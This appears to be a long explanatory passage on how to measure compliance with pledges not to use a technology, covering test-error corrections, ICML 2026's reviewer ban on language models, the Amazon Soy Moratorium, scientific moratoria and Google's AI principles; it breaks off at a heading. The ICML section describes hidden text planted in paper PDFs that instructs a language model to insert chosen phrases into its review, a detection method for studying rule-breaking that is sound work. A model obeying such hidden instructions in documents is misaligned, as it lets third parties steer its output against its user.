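| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated breach rate when 15% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 15.0% |
| 80% | 99% | 17.7% |
| 60% | 99% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 95% | 13.3% |
| 80% | 85% | 0% |

In the last row, false alarms could account for every positive. Sampling adds more uncertainty, and the correction magnifies it. If the 15% came from 200 signers, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 11% to 24%, even if the investigator knew the test's error rates exactly.

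A test may be accurate enough to estimate what share of signers broke the promise but not to justify punishing any of them. If only 10 of 1,000 signers had used the technology, a test that caught 8 of them and wrongly flagged about 10 others would be wrong about more than half of the signers it flagged. An investigator could still correct the total for these errors, but couldn't tell which signers had broken the promise.

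Sensitivity also depends on when the animals are tested. Suppose a laboratory detects 80% of animals that carry a residue, but the residue lasts only 30 days and a producer treats each animal once, at a random time in its last 150 days. Only a fifth of the treated animals would still carry the residue at slaughter, so a test at that point would detect 16% of all treated animals, and this is the sensitivity to use in the formula.

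### When no signer tests positive

If *n* randomly chosen signers all test negative, the breach rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. The usual upper bound is the highest rate at which a run of negative results would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − rate × sensitivity)^*n* = 0.05

For all but very small samples, the solution is close to:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × sensitivity)

With 60 perfect tests and no positives, the upper bound on the share of signers breaking the promise is 3 ÷ 60, or about 5%. If the tests have a sensitivity of 80%, the bound rises to 3 ÷ 48, or about 6.3%. With the 16% sensitivity of the badly timed test, it is about 31%, so 60 negative results would be compatible with nearly a third of signers breaking the promise. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 perfect tests with no positives.

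These bounds apply only if the investigator picks the signers at random and gives them no warning. A signer who knows the date of a test can stop using the technology in time to pass.

Where no test exists, the sensitivity is zero, and finding no violations puts no upper bound on the share of signers who break the pledge. For example, a dairy that has never discovered a farmer breaking a pledge not to use rBST has learned almost nothing about how many do, unless it has some other way of finding out.

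### Peer reviewers who agreed not to use language models

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in its field, relies on thousands of researchers to review submitted papers. Many must review in return for submitting a paper of their own. For its 2026 conference, ICML introduced two rules on reviewers' use of language models. Some reviewers could use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper. Others agreed not to use them at all.

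*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a statement by the conference's organisers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that reviewers stated which rule they preferred and that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to follow the ban. But the conference did require 486 reviewers whom it recruited later to follow the ban. Reviewers affirmed on the review form that they had followed their assigned rule. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, the conference could reject the papers of reviewers who broke their assigned rule.

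The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that a person reading the page wouldn't see, with instructions for a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, then searched the submitted reviews for them. A person checked every match, since a reviewer might have noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

They found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

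Reviewers working under the ban wrote roughly 53,000 reviews, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), and 795 of these, or about 1.5%, contained the phrases. The organisers' figure was about 1% because they also counted reviews written under the permissive rule in the total. About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the ban, so the conference caught between 4% and 5% of them at least once.

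Many more had used a language model. In July 2026, about two months after the reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey. Of 732 reviewers under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using one. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

| Method | What it covered | Share with evidence of a breach |
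|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | About 53,000 reviews | 1.5% |
| Hidden phrases | About 11,000 reviewers | Between 4% and 5% |
| Anonymous survey | 732 reviewers | 22.5% |
| Pangram | 500 reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the ban | 51.8% |

The figures differ partly because a reviewer wrote about five reviews on average and may have used a language model for only one. But the hidden phrases also missed most breaches. The survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught, about 46 of every 1,000 under the ban. If 22.5% of the other 954 also used a language model, that adds about 215, so the phrases exposed fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the promise.

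That estimate is reliable only if the respondents were typical, and they made up less than 7% of the reviewers under the ban. They were also unusually conscientious, since 41% of them had received the conference's highest award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this raised the share who admitted use only to 23.3%, but it can't correct for reviewers who didn't respond because they had something to hide.

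The detection rate was low partly because the method mainly detects reviewers who upload the PDF, ask for a review and paste in the result. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time, but that sensitivity applies only to this kind of use. If reviewers asked a model to explain a difficult passage or tidy up their own paragraphs, their reviews would usually not contain the phrases. These were the most common uses among all surveyed reviewers who had used a model, under either rule. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Using 80% in the correction formula gives an estimate that 1.9% of reviews broke the ban, which is probably far too low.

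Pangram's result may be too high, because the program can mistake human writing for a model's. But if the survey's rate of about 25% were correct, Pangram would have to misclassify more than a third of human-written reviews to produce a rate of 52%, even if it caught every real breach. More likely, some reviewers didn't admit breaking the promise, or breaches were more common among those who didn't answer the survey.

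### Whether the ban changed anything

The conference randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to either a ban on AI or a permissive rule. All of them were willing to work under either rule, and their papers allowed both. In a sample of reviews, the AI detector Pangram classed 48.2% as human-written in the group under the ban and 35.4% in the permissive group. The ban therefore lowered the share of reviews with signs of AI by about 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 19 points.

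This estimate of the ban's effect is more trustworthy than Pangram's estimate of the breach rate. If the program makes mistakes equally often in both groups, the false alarms cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

true difference = observed difference ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The divisor can't exceed 1, so the program's mistakes make the effect look smaller than it is. If the program had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, for example, the true difference would be about 16 points. The experiment compared a ban with partial permission. Comparing a ban with no rule at all might have shown a larger effect.

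The reviewers' own answers suggest a much larger difference. Only 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive rule. That 69-point gap is partly due to which reviewers chose each rule, and many permitted uses leave no trace in the text. But among reviewers who had chosen their rule, Pangram found signs of AI in 41% of reviews under the ban and 71% under the permissive rule, a gap of only 30 points. Some reviewers under the ban probably hid their use, as the crowd workers seem to have done after a direct request.

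### How to avoid accusing honest reviewers

If ICML had relied on a detector like Pangram to punish reviewers, it would have done a lot of harm, even if the detector were very accurate. A detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 530 of 53,000 honest reviews. Some people also write like a language model, so the same reviewers might face accusations year after year.

The hidden phrases avoid this problem because the organisers, not the reviewers, supply the randomness. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method and proved a limit on its false accusations. In one version, the hidden instruction asks for an invented citation, such as a surname and a year, drawn from about 110,000 possibilities. An honest reviewer doesn't know which citation the organisers drew. If a review happens to contain one of the possible citations, the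 chance that it is the chosen one is only 1 in 110,000, whatever the reviewer's style. Over a whole conference:

chance of any false accusation ≤ (number of times honest reviews contain a possible phrase) ÷ (number of possible phrases)

If 1,100 honest reviews each contained one of the possible citations, the chance of accusing at least one of their writers would be at most 1%. When too many reviews contain possible phrases, the organisers can exclude some reviews or phrases from the check until the maximum chance of a false accusation is acceptable, provided they don't look at which phrases they drew when choosing what to exclude.

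ICML required two phrases, which made a coincidence far less likely. If each of the 53,000 reviews happened to contain eight phrases from the dictionary, the chance that at least one review contained both phrases chosen for its paper would be about 1 in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues published the same figure for the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban.

This protection makes the method less sensitive. Rao and colleagues found that invented citations appeared in 98.6% of machine-written reviews with the best hiding technique, and that over 94% of the marked reviews kept the mark after a second model paraphrased them. But in those tests, a model wrote the complete review from the paper. The ICML results suggest that reviewers mostly used models in other ways.

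### Estimating AI use without judging any single review

An investigator can estimate how many signers broke the promise without identifying them. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the text in thousands of peer reviews came from a language model, without classifying any single review. The estimates cover all substantial use, whether or not the conference had banned it.

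For example, suppose that "commendable" appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 20% of sentences written by a model. If it appears in 3% of sentences in a new collection, the model wrote an estimated (3 − 1) ÷ (20 − 1), or about 10.5%, of them. This is the correction formula, with the word as a test that has 20% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The word can't show whether a model wrote a particular sentence, because people use it too, but over thousands of sentences it gives a usable estimate.

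Liang and colleagues used all the adjectives in the reviews at once. They learned how often people use each one from reviews that predated ChatGPT, and how often a model does by giving ChatGPT the same papers and reviewing instructions. If *P* is the probability of a sentence *x* when a person writes it, and *Q* its probability when a model does, the probability of the sentence in a mixed collection is:

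(1 − *α*) × *P*(*x*) + *α* × *Q*(*x*)

Here *α* is the share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. The researchers multiplied these probabilities over all the sentences and chose the *α* that made the product largest, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. They tested the method on artificial collections with true shares they had set between 0 and 25%, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. On reviews from the conference used for training, the method had an error of 1.8 points, compared with at least 6.2 points for methods that classified each text separately.

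The table shows the estimated share of sentences that came from a language model at four conferences.

| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) | No data | 16.9% |

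The true share before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so the middle column shows roughly how far the method overestimates. Reviews for the *Nature* group of journals showed no significant increase. The estimate barely rose when the researchers had ChatGPT correct only spelling and grammar, but it rose more when a model expanded a reviewer's notes into full paragraphs. The method would therefore miss some of the light editing that ICML's ban prohibited.

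Knowing what share of sentences a model wrote isn't enough to work out how many reviewers used one. If a model wrote 10% of the sentences, one reviewer in ten may have generated everything, or every reviewer may have generated a tenth. Rao and colleagues cite a separate study of the same ICLR conference, which found that at least 15.8% of reviews had some help from AI. That finding is compatible with a model having written 10.6% of the sentences.

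These estimates are also old. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reported that an AI conference in 2025 found 21% of its reviews were likely AI-generated. Repeating the method today would be harder, because newer models favour different words and people pick up words from the models they use. Reviews from before ChatGPT are therefore a less reliable guide to how people write now, so the method might mistake some human sentences for AI-generated ones.

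### Asking about breaches that people won't admit

Some uses leave no evidence that a test could detect, such as asking a language model to explain a paper or giving a cow a hormone that her milk already contains. An investigator can ask signers directly, but those who broke the promise have reason to lie. Indirect questioning protects them because a person's answer doesn't reveal whether that person broke the promise.

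In a list experiment, the investigator randomly divides respondents into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed more than five papers this year", and reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four plus "I used a language model in a review where I had agreed not to". Because the groups are alike on average, any difference in their answers should come from the extra statement:

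breach rate = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

If the average count is 2.1 with the extra statement and 1.9 without it, the estimated breach rate is 20%. The method works only if respondents count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. A person for whom all five statements are true reveals the breach by answering "five", so the investigator should choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true for the same person.

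In another method, called randomised response, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little, because half of the respondents say it whether or not they broke the pledge. The share of "yes" answers is 50% plus half the breach rate, so if 60% say "yes", the breach rate is 20%. The method works like a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%, and the correction formula gives the same answer: (0.60 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.50 − 1) = 20%. Respondents who distrust the method may still say "no" after tossing heads, which would make the estimate too low.

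This privacy makes the estimates less precise. With the 732 ICML reviewers who reported working under the ban, a direct question has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The coin would have increased it to about 7 points, and a list experiment to about 14, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1 in the counts. Indirect questioning is therefore worthwhile only when direct answers are badly wrong. They may have been at ICML, where Pangram found signs of AI in more than twice the share of reviews that the direct answers would suggest. For a pledge with only 20 signers, neither method would help, because the margin of error would be larger than almost any plausible breach rate.

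## Pledges by whole industries and professions: leakage, lone defectors and how pledges end

When nearly every company in an industry signs the same pledge, each signer has less reason to fear that a rival will use the technology to undercut it. But the pledge can fail even if all its signers keep their word. Outsiders may do more of what the signers have given up, a single outsider may do the one thing the signers wanted to prevent, or the signers may end the pledge together.

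### How soy traders came to refuse soybeans from cleared forest

In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against clearing Amazon rainforest to grow soybeans. Facing threats of a boycott, soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land. Their pact, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, differs from a typical pledge not to use a technology because it restricted a farming practice and bound the buyers, not the farmers and landowners who cleared the land. But researchers have measured its effects unusually well.

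The signers bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, according to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026). They first agreed to a temporary measure, renewed it several times, and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. They also relaxed it once, moving the cut-off date for clearing from July 2006 to July 2008 to match a date in Brazil's Forest Code, according to an earlier manuscript of the article, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil’s Soy Moratorium*.

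The pact was stricter than the law, which requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land and lets them clear the rest, according to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). The signers refused soy from any land cleared after the cut-off, even if the clearing was legal.

Breaches were much easier to detect than with hormones in milk, because satellites can photograph cleared forest. The monitoring system combined satellite images with government farm registers, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. Traders had to stop buying from farms that broke the rule, and independent auditors reviewed their supplier lists every year. All the traders shared the monitoring system, so none had to build its own. *Success in the Amazon*, a news release from the University of California, Santa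 Barbara, reports that about 98.6% of the soy grown in the region complied.

### How much forest the pact saved

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that about 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest before the moratorium, and only about 1% did afterwards. The area under soy kept growing, mostly on land that farmers had cleared years earlier. So soy growers changed where they planted, but these figures don't measure how much forest the moratorium saved, because ranchers or speculators might have cleared the same forest for other purposes, and the Brazilian government was tightening its own controls on deforestation in the same years.

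Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the pact from those controls in a study published in 2020. The government's policies covered parts of both the Amazon rainforest and the Cerrado, a neighbouring region of savannah and forest, whereas the pact covered only the Amazon. It also concerned only soy, so it should have mattered most on land suitable for growing it. The researchers therefore extended the difference-in-differences method with a further comparison. In outline:

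effect = (change on soy-suitable land − change on other land, in the Amazon) − (the same difference in the Cerrado)

They estimated that between 2006 and 2016 deforestation in the soy-suitable parts of the Amazon was 35% lower than it would have been without the pact. That is a difference of 1.8 million hectares, though *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* gives a margin of error of 0.9 million hectares either way. Much of the forest saved was outside soy farms. Landowners clear forest partly in the hope of selling the land to a soy grower, and the pact made such land less valuable.

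Another study, summarised by the food systems publisher TABLE, estimated the effect at 57% in the municipalities that the pact covered. That figure covers only forest cleared directly for soy, so it doesn't contradict the 35%.

A similar promise in Indonesia shows that the pact's effectiveness did not come from high compliance. Many palm oil mill owners and refiners have pledged not to produce or buy oil from newly deforested land. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) compared plantations supplying mills whose owners had made this pledge with those supplying other mills. The table shows the share of forest cleared for oil palm each year.

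| | 2001–2012, before companies carried out the pledges | 2018–2020, with the pledges in full effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 328 plantations linked to a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 points |
| 164 plantations with no such link | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 points |

The pledged companies could truthfully report that their suppliers had almost stopped clearing forest, but other companies' suppliers had almost stopped too. The difference between the two groups' changes was a statistically insignificant 0.12 percentage points. Stigler and colleagues attribute the fall in both groups to economic conditions and government policies that made clearing less attractive. The pledges might matter more if palm oil became more profitable and growers wanted to expand again.

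The study may have missed some of the pledges' influence on the comparison group. By 2020, companies with pledges controlled about 83% of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, so a plantation whose mill owner had made no pledge might still have had to satisfy a refiner that had. When the researchers classified plantations by refiner instead, they again found no significant effect, but the comparison group then had only 27 plantations, and its earlier trend differed from that of the other plantations.

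### Where the clearing went

Leakage makes *d*, the change among those outside a pledge, positive. In the soy trade, for example, a farmer can sell beans from newly cleared land to a trader who hasn't signed, or through a middleman to one who has. Growers can also take over cattle pasture, and the ranchers can then clear forest elsewhere. If the pact makes soy scarcer, its price rises and farmers in other regions have more reason to expand.

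The pact was weak where traders bought soy through middlemen. Only 45% of traders wrote the cut-off date and the pact's rules into their contracts with these indirect suppliers, according to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*. In 2018, farmers grew soy on about 88,000 hectares cleared after the cut-off date, equal to 4.8% of the deforestation in the monitored area.

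Heilmayr and colleagues found little sign that the pact had moved clearing to cattle ranches or the Cerrado. Gibbs, a co-author, suggested that similar agreements among beef companies had helped. But leakage is difficult to detect by comparing regions, because the clearing may move into the comparison region. Suppose that without a pact two neighbouring regions would each lose 100 hectares of forest. A pact in one region reduces clearing there by 40 hectares, but half of that clearing moves to the other. The first region then loses 60 hectares and the second 120. A researcher who compares them will credit the pact with saving 60 hectares, although it saved 40 in its own region and only 20 overall. Spillovers therefore exaggerate the pact's benefit, whereas in the 33/50 Program they could hide part of it.

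Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used an economic model of world farming instead. They simulated the years 2011 to 2016 with and without the pact, letting prices, trade and land use adjust:

| | Hectares of forest |
|---|---|
| Clearing that the pact prevented in the areas it covered | 409,000 |
| Net saving after extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil | 194,000 |
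| Net saving after extra clearing in other countries | 180,000 |

Leakage within Brazil cancelled 53% of the gross saving, while leakage abroad cancelled about 3%. In the model, American farmers used existing farmland to make up much of the lost production. The leakage rate would probably be higher for a crop such as oil palm, which grows mainly where there is tropical forest.

These simulated results depend on how the model represents farmers' decisions. The gross saving of about 82,000 hectares a year is also less than half of Heilmayr and colleagues' central estimate, though close to the bottom of their range. Even so, the model explains how a pact covering 90% of a region's soy could have so much leakage. Only 10% of Brazil's forests were in municipalities where the signers bought at least three quarters of the soy. An industry's pledge can thus cover nearly all current trade in a product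 but not most of the places where production could expand.

Some of the gap was in the Cerrado, where seven companies handling 66% of soy production had made similar promises. According to the study that TABLE summarises, none seems to have fully carried them out. The study estimates that direct deforestation for soy there between 2006 and 2015 could have been 46% lower if they had.

### How the soy pact ended

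The pact ended because staying in it became expensive. Farmers' groups had long objected that the traders were refusing soy from legally cleared land. Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, passed a law restricting tax incentives for companies that follow such pacts. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026).

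The traders also risked being treated as a cartel, because they were competitors jointly refusing to buy from certain suppliers. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened an investigation and in late September 2025 decided to suspend the pact from the start of 2026. In November a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, halted all proceedings on whether the pact was legal until the full court had ruled, as TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* reports. But the tax law came into force in January as planned.

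On 5 January 2026, without waiting for the ruling, the trade association Abiove, whose members include Cargill, Bunge and ADM, announced that it was withdrawing from the soy moratorium. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reports that Amaggi and Glencore, which Abiove doesn't represent, left too. Abiove said that individual companies could remain if they gave up the tax breaks, but by July the pact's website listed no signatories.

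In August, the Supreme Court upheld the state tax laws and also found the pact constitutional, which ended the cartel cases. Dino reasoned that companies were free to follow a stricter buying policy and states were free to set conditions on their tax breaks. The ruling removed the risk of large damages claims, but companies still had a financial reason to leave. Abiove's president, André Nassar, thought its members were unlikely to rejoin, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental*.

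Mato Grosso's tax law raised *G*, the gain from abandoning a promise in the earlier condition, for every signer at once. It rewarded companies for leaving their agreement, whereas the threat of a tax had kept Belgium's battery makers in theirs. A trader that stayed in alone would also have had to compete with rivals that still received the tax breaks.

Soy farmers' losses seem to have been small, so they don't easily explain the opposition. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference in the prices that farmers received inside and outside the area covered by the pact, which also counts against the idea that the traders were fixing prices. Soy farms in the Amazon had only about 60,000 hectares of forest left that their owners could legally clear, less than 1% of the area under soy, and they had 1.7 million hectares of already cleared land onto which soy could expand. The researchers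 suspect that much of the opposition came from people who hoped to profit by clearing land at the frontier. Whoever they were, the opponents had not signed the pact and so could not withdraw from it, but they could lobby the state government. Outsiders who lose money because of a pledge have a reason to seek a law against it.

It's too early to say how the end of the pact has affected the forest. Rausch and colleagues expect 1.4 million more hectares of deforestation over ten years than if the pact had continued, give or take 0.67 million. They applied the earlier estimate of the pact's effect to recent rates of clearing, which assumes that the pact would have been as effective in the coming decade as it was between 2006 and 2016. Two of the co-authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which supported the pact in court.

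A soy producers' association told the court that deforestation had fallen by 38% in the first half of 2026, after the traders left, and that the warnings were therefore unfounded. Abiove replied that the fall confirmed the lasting benefits of the pact and public policy. Neither argument is convincing, because both rely on a change over time without a comparison group. A better test would repeat the comparison between the Amazon and the Cerrado using data after January 2026.

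### Promises with a deadline

Many food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain year. This is closer to a pledge not to use a technology, since the cage is a technology, but again the buyers sign the pledge while the farmers own the cages. The deadline gives farmers time to build new housing, but until then a company can keep buying eggs from caged hens without breaking its promise.

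Once the deadline has passed, the share of promises fulfilled depends on how silent companies are counted, because the animal-welfare groups that track these promises rely largely on what companies disclose. Suppose 100 companies have reached their deadlines, and 60 report that they have finished, 10 report that they have not, and 30 say nothing. The fulfilment rate is 86% among companies that reported and 60% if silence counts as failure. It could be as high as 90% if every silent company has finished. Companies that have missed a deadline have less reason to publish their figures, so leaving out the silent ones probably makes the rate too high.

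Even a correct rate doesn't measure the effect on hens. A large supermarket chain and a small restaurant group each count as one promise, and farmers can still sell eggs from caged hens to buyers who have promised nothing. If cage-free buyers buy from farms that had already given up cages, the number of caged hens may not change.

Many companies that pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions fall behind schedule before the deadline. In *Behind Schedule*, Aldy, Bolton and colleagues studied large and medium-sized American companies that had set themselves targets. They drew a straight line from each company's starting emissions to its target and checked whether the company was cutting fast enough to follow it. Measured over ten years, 72% were behind, compared with 56% over the latest three years. The average shortfall was 5.8 percentage points, but the median was only 3.1, because a few companies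 were far behind. A straight line is a fairly lenient standard, since the easiest cuts usually come first.

Investors seem to have cared little about weakened promises. In February 2023 the oil company BP lowered its promised cut in oil and gas production by 2030 from 40% to 25%, and its share price rose. The rise was probably due to the very high profits BP announced at the same time, but Aldy and colleagues found little evidence of a backlash in general. If shareholders were the main source of the penalty *F*, these signers had little to fear from weakening a promise before it fell due.

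### Letting each signer choose a limit

Companies that set their own emissions targets can also meet them by choosing easy ones. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim tested this in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025), using a game with 371 participants recruited at the National University of Singapore. The game imitated international climate agreements, in which each country proposes its own target and may decline to join.

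The participants played online in groups of three. In each round every player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. A player's chance of a disaster depended on the group's total production:

chance of disaster = (total production ÷ 100)²

A player who escaped disaster earned 12 points per unit produced, and one who suffered it earned nothing that round. The group did best if each player produced 19.2 units, which put the risk of disaster at 33% and expected earnings at about 154 points each. But if two players did so, the third could expect about 194 points by producing 33.5 units, which would cut the others' expected earnings to about 111 each. If every player maximized their own expected earnings given what the others produced, each would produce 25.8 units, the risk would rise to 60%, and expected earnings would be about 124 points each.

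All groups played three rounds without an agreement. In some groups, the players then made pledges for the next 15 rounds, renewing them every three rounds. Each player proposed a limit on their own production, the group voted on the set of limits, and each player decided whether to join. Some groups also fined players 8 points for every unit above their limit. In others, players rated one another after each round, and the researchers had a tree planted in the name of whoever finished with the best reputation.

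| Rules | Average production | Players who joined | Joiners' pledges below their earlier production | Joiners' pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Ratings only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

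Most players joined and kept their pledges, but none of the rules lowered production. The average pledge was between 25 and 26 units, more than players produced without pledges. Fines improved compliance, but players could avoid them by pledging a high limit or not joining. The group with 98% compliance had the highest average production, although the differences in production between groups were not statistically significant.

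Students playing for about 11 Singapore dollars are a limited guide to how governments or companies behave. The experiment also didn't test a fixed common rule, which no-use pledges normally have. In an earlier experiment that Del Ponte and colleagues discuss, players contributed more to a shared good when they agreed on one commitment for everybody than when each made a separate one. The soy pact had such a common rule, with the same cut-off date for every trader.

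### Two attempts by scientists to hold back

A pledge that prevents only some uses is not enough when a single use causes the harm the signers fear. Biologists have twice tried to hold back research with this risk, with different results.

In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee worried that such bacteria might escape and infect people. Some scientists had wanted to do this work, including Berg, who had planned an experiment with a monkey virus and postponed it when colleagues raised concerns.

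The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to let most of the research resume under safety precautions matched to the risk, while still ruling out the most dangerous experiments. No breach of the pause came to light. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so breaches may have gone undetected, but a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble benefiting from it. Researchers gain credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach to the colleagues who judged their papers and grant applications.

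The attempt to hold back heritable gene editing did not prevent its use. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had not broken a promise, because the declaration came from the organisers and individual scientists did not sign it.

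Many more people could have edited human embryos in 2018 than could have done recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Recombinant DNA was a new technique then, and relatively few laboratories had mastered it. By 2018 gene editing was cheap and widespread, and many fertility clinics had the skills to handle embryos, so somebody was more likely to go ahead despite broad support for restraint.

The length of the pause also mattered. Scientists in 1974 were giving up a few months of work, and they knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the question. The 2015 statement had no end date and named nobody who could decide when society had agreed, so a scientist who wanted to be first had no reason to expect permission after a short wait.

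Funders also had more influence over recombinant DNA research than over embryo editing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of the country's biological research, and Berg's committee had asked its director to consider drawing up guidelines. The NIH issued them in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, so researchers who ignored them could lose their funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies in the same way. The NIH had also refused to fund the editing of human embryos, but that gave it no influence over a scientist in China who had raised his own money.

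Binding rules on gene editing, at least in China, came only after the births that the summit's organisers had hoped to prevent, whereas the rules on recombinant DNA came about 16 months after Asilomar, while scientists were still cooperating. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what He Jiankui had done, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

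## AI companies' bans on particular uses

Several AI companies have promised not to build or sell their systems for particular uses, such as weapons or police surveillance. These promises are closer to ordinary no-use pledges than promises to withhold models with dangerous abilities are, because nobody has to measure what a model can do to decide whether the promise applies. Google limited its own projects, while IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of facial recognition. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote bans into their customer terms, so they keep their promises only if they refuse or cut off customers who want to use their systems in banned ways.

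Each company made its promise separately, without a common text like the soy pact's, and could withdraw by editing a web page.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense use AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, Google published principles that listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

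- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would accept a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and any other technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone to do so;
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

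Google's list left room for military work. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (*Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*). The list might not even have ruled out Project Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage can help someone aim a missile, but its principal purpose may be to save analysts' time.

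This vagueness makes it hard to say whether Google kept the promise. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence establishment. Some Google employees protested that the military could use the service for surveillance or targeting. Google replied that the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Outsiders could not inspect what the government ran on the service, so neither side could publicly prove its case.

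*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the four categories were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February, after just under six years and eight months. In a blog post the same day, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, defended the new principles, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out any particular application.

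EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from an American privacy group, accused the company of breaking its promise. The change counts here as a withdrawal rather than a breach, because Google removed the promise openly and nobody has shown that it built a banned weapon beforehand. Either way, an employee who had stayed at Google in 2018 because of the list would have lost the assurance they relied on.

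Google cited only geopolitics for the change, but commercial and political motives are also plausible. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Competitors were also moving into defence, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In 2018 Google had been under pressure from employees, whom it needed to keep. By 2025 military customers were offering more, and the company had less to fear from a walkout.

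### OpenAI's ban on military use

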